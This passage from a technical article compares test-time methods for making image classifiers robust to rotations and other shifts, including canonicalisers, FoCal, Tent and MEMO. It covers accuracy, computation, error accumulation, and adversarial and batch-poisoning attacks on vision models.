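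| Network | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 62.4 | 40% |
| ViT | 79.4 / 72.7 | 58.8 / 71.2 | 35% |
| CLIP | 77.1 / 75.2 | 67.0 / 73.9 | 22% |

Most photos in ordinary collections are upright, so applying FoCal to every image would lower the overall accuracy of all three networks. Using a gate to skip FoCal on familiar images reduces this loss.

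Fine-tuning on rotated copies lowered upright accuracy less in Panigrahi and Mondal's experiments, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Those networks had to handle only ten classes and four angles, so the loss on ImageNet could be larger.

Tent carries a similar risk, because it updates the weights on every batch, including batches of ordinary pictures that the classifier already handled well.

### Prior knowledge, batches and computation

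Tent's main practical advantage is that its user doesn't have to specify the shift in advance. Every method that reliably handles large rotations needs someone to specify the transformations before training or before the search.

| Method | What the user specifies | Images needed together | Classifier runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on transformed copies | Range of transformations | 1 | 1 forward |
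| Restricted weights | Group and cut-off | 1 | 1 forward |
| Trained canonicaliser | Group | 1 | 1 forward, plus the canonicaliser |
| Energy search, quarter-turns | Group | 1 | 4 forward |
| Energy search, affine | Ranges to search | 1 | About 60 evaluations in Lindner and colleagues' tests |
| Tent | Nothing about the transformation | Usually 64 or more | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| MEMO | Kinds of distorted copy | 1 | 1 forward and 1 backward per copy, then 1 forward |
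| Configurable network with a sensor | Range of transformations | 1 | 1 forward |
| Configurable network with a search | Range of transformations | About 4, all transformed alike | Several hundred forward |

The energy searches in the table use the classifier's own outputs or features. FoCal uses larger networks, and the computation it needs depends on which of them it runs. Singhal and colleagues left out the diffusion model in their classification experiments to save computation. Without it, FoCal took 2.6 trillion operations per image with eight angles and CLIP as the classifier, compared with 0.33 trillion for CLIP alone. Test-time augmentation over eight angles also takes 2.6 trillion. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, CLIP's accuracy was 65.4% alone, 82.8% with test-time augmentation and 93.7% with FoCal.

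They did use the diffusion model for segmentation, at ten noise levels for each of four rotations. The computation rose to 19.1 trillion operations, and each image took 0.94 seconds on their hardware. Colour correction took 5.2 seconds with 35 candidates, even without the diffusion model. Scoring the candidates of an exhaustive search in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

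Tent runs the network fewer times, but it must keep the forward pass's intermediate values in memory for the backward pass, which can be a problem on small devices. A configurable network needs no backward passes after deployment because it only mixes stored weights. On one of the two devices Saukh and colleagues used, their configurable network needed 2.4 times less working memory than an equally accurate network trained on transformed copies.

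Tent also works in fewer settings because it requires a batch. In many of its tests, *The Batch Size Can Be One* reports results close to zero for Tent and several of its successors. A canonicaliser processes each image separately, so it can handle a single photograph or a stream of pictures, each at a different angle.

### Errors that last

When a canonicaliser rotates an image wrongly, the mistake affects only that image. With Tent, a bad update changes the weights used to classify later images, and any wrong predictions on those images feed into the next update. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists this accumulation of errors as a weakness of entropy minimisation.

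Weight adaptation can fail because of the order of the images. *Adapt in the Wild* tested Tent on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions while the mix of classes in the stream kept changing. In three tests, Tent's average accuracy was 2.1%, 22.0% and 47.3%. Even in the best of these, it scored 76.1% on one corruption and 1.4% on another. A canonicaliser with a fixed energy would give each image the same canonical form whatever order the images came in.

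Weight updates can also outlast the shift that caused them. Suppose a camera slips onto its side for an hour before someone straightens it. A canonicaliser handles each image separately, so the earlier sideways images don't affect how it treats the next one, but Tent starts from weights adapted to an hour of sideways images. MEMO avoids this by restoring the original weights after every image, but that also discards anything useful the model has learned about the camera.

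### Fog, noise and new viewpoints

Weight adaptation has the advantage when no transformation in the group can repair the picture. All rotations of a noisy photograph are equally noisy, so a canonicaliser for rotations can at best return an upright noisy photograph. Subtracting the noise isn't possible either, because its values vary from pixel to pixel and are unknown.

Real fog thickens with distance and hides detail, so a single brightness and contrast correction doesn't fit the whole picture. A canonicaliser could largely undo fog that was equally thick everywhere, because such fog would only lighten the picture and reduce its contrast. Neither method restores the hidden detail, but Tent can adjust the network's internal channels to make better use of what remains.

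Generative models make canonicalisation possible for transformations that have no inverse, such as a change of viewpoint. Singhal and colleagues used one to produce 60 views of an object from a single picture, then used FoCal to select the view with the lowest energy. On the worst of the original viewpoints, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 62.0%. The generator has to fill in the side of the object that the picture doesn't show. The process took 13.3 seconds per image.

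### Attacks that choose the rotation

A classifier's average accuracy over random angles can overstate its accuracy against an attacker who chooses the angle. Suppose it labels an image correctly at 90% of angles, and its errors at ten well-separated angles are independent. An attacker who tries all ten will find at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) demonstrated such attacks in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tried a grid of small rotations and shifts on each image and looked for one that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy was far lower under this attack than under random rotations and shifts. Searching the grid revealed more errors than a gradient-based attack did, and training against tiny pixel changes gave little protection.

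An exact canonicaliser makes this attack useless, because every rotation of an image gets the same label. In Panigrahi and Mondal's experiments, the ResNet50 with a canonicaliser scored 97.16% on CIFAR-10, averaged over quarter-turns. Since its predictions are exactly invariant, its accuracy against the worst quarter-turn must also be 97.16%. The network fine-tuned on rotated copies averaged 94.77%, but its worst-case accuracy could be much lower. *Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) also found that undoing rotations made classifiers more robust, though errors from the pixel grid limited the gain.

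An attacker can exploit those errors. If the search covers eight angles, the attacker can choose a rotation halfway between two of them, which leaves the largest possible tilt. If it covers a limited range of scales, the attacker can choose a scale just outside that range. The attacker can also exploit a gate, because any rotated version with an energy below the threshold reaches the classifier uncorrected. These attacks are inferences from how the methods work, not demonstrated results.

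In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found that as networks were trained on larger rotations, they became more robust to rotations but less robust to small adversarial changes to the pixels. Canonicalisation with fixed weights avoids this effect of training, but it doesn't protect the classifier against pixel changes.

### Inputs that mislead the energy

Adding a canonicaliser gives an attacker who can alter pixels a second target. The attacker can change which version of the image has the lowest energy without attacking the classifier itself.

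A simple bound shows which images are most exposed. Let $m$ be the difference in energy between the best candidate and the next best. Suppose that changing the pixels by $\delta$ changes the energy of any candidate by at most $L\|\delta\|$. For quarter-turns, which don't alter the size of $\delta$, the attacker must raise one energy or lower the other until they meet, which requires

$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{m}{2L}.$$

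The curled-up dog in the section on continuity had energies of 1.20 and 1.21, so the gap $m$ was only 0.01, and noise too faint to see was enough to change which orientation had the lower energy. If the upside-down version had an energy of 2.0, the same bound would require a change 80 times as large.

The logit energy looks particularly exposed because an attacker can lower it by raising all the logits together, without making any class more probable. Large separate networks such as CLIP may be harder to mislead by accident, but attackers can compute their gradients too, since the weights of many versions are public. This argument, too, is based on the formulas rather than on an actual attack on a canonicaliser.

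Configurable networks have a similar weakness. Saukh and colleagues warn that the transformation parameter gives attackers another input to manipulate, although they don't demonstrate an attack. An attacker who falsified the motion sensor's reading could make the device load weights for the wrong angle without altering the image.

### Poisoned batches

Malicious inputs can change the labels that a model adapted at test time gives to other people's images. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) added a small share of malicious images to a test batch. The adapted classifiers then misclassified images in the same batch that the attacker hadn't altered. The attack worked against six adaptation methods.

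One way an attacker can affect the other images in a batch is by shifting the normalisation statistics. If a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 61 ordinary images, and an attacker adds three images that each produce a value of 20, the batch mean rises to 0.94 and the standard deviation to 4.34. An ordinary image with a value of 2, which is a strong response without the attack, then has a normalised value of only 0.24.

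Malicious images can also change the weights in ways that lower accuracy on later inputs, as *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated.

A canonicaliser with a fixed energy and a fixed classifier isn't vulnerable to either attack, because one image doesn't affect how another is classified. Neither is MEMO if it restores both the weights and the statistics after each image. The attacks didn't involve rotation, but they exploit the sharing of statistics and weights across images, which Tent relies on under any distribution shift.

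### Canonicalising first and adapting to what remains

A program could use a canonicaliser to remove the rotation and then adapt the weights to the fog. The order matters because Tent works poorly when every picture in a batch has a different angle, and canonicalising first would give it a batch in a common pose.

The combination can also be exactly invariant. Let $A$ be any rule that computes new weights from a batch of canonical forms. If each image $x_i$ arrives with its own transformation $g_i$, then

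$$A\big(h(g_1 \cdot x_1), \dots, h(g_n \cdot x_n)\big) = A\big(h(x_1), \dots, h(x_n)\big),$$

because $h(g_i \cdot x_i) = h(x_i)$ for every image. The adapted weights are the same however the images were rotated, and so are the predictions. This remains true over a whole stream of batches, since each update starts from the same weights as before. It assumes an exact canonicaliser and no random choices in the adaptation.

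The main risk is that fog or noise may make the energy unreliable before the program has adapted. Recomputing the energy with the adapted classifier might help, but it could also create a harmful feedback loop. If the canonicaliser leaves a dog on its side, Tent makes the classifier more confident about sideways dogs. A logit energy computed from the new weights may then favour the sideways pose for the next dog. Keeping the energy fixed avoids this loop, and excluding canonical forms that still have a high energy would keep the worst errors out of the updates.

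No experiment seems to have tested these proposals for combining a canonicaliser with Tent. The evidence for hybrids, such as FoCal's one-point gain with rotated training copies, comes from training before deployment. Networks that Kaba, Mondal and their colleagues trained on a canonicaliser's outputs could likewise learn to compensate for its recurring errors. A canonicaliser that searches over eight angles could also handle large rotations, leaving tilts of up to 22.5 degrees to restricted weights. Restricting the weights raised the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' ViT by 2.2 points for rotations of up to 15 degrees and by 3.3 points for those of up to 30.
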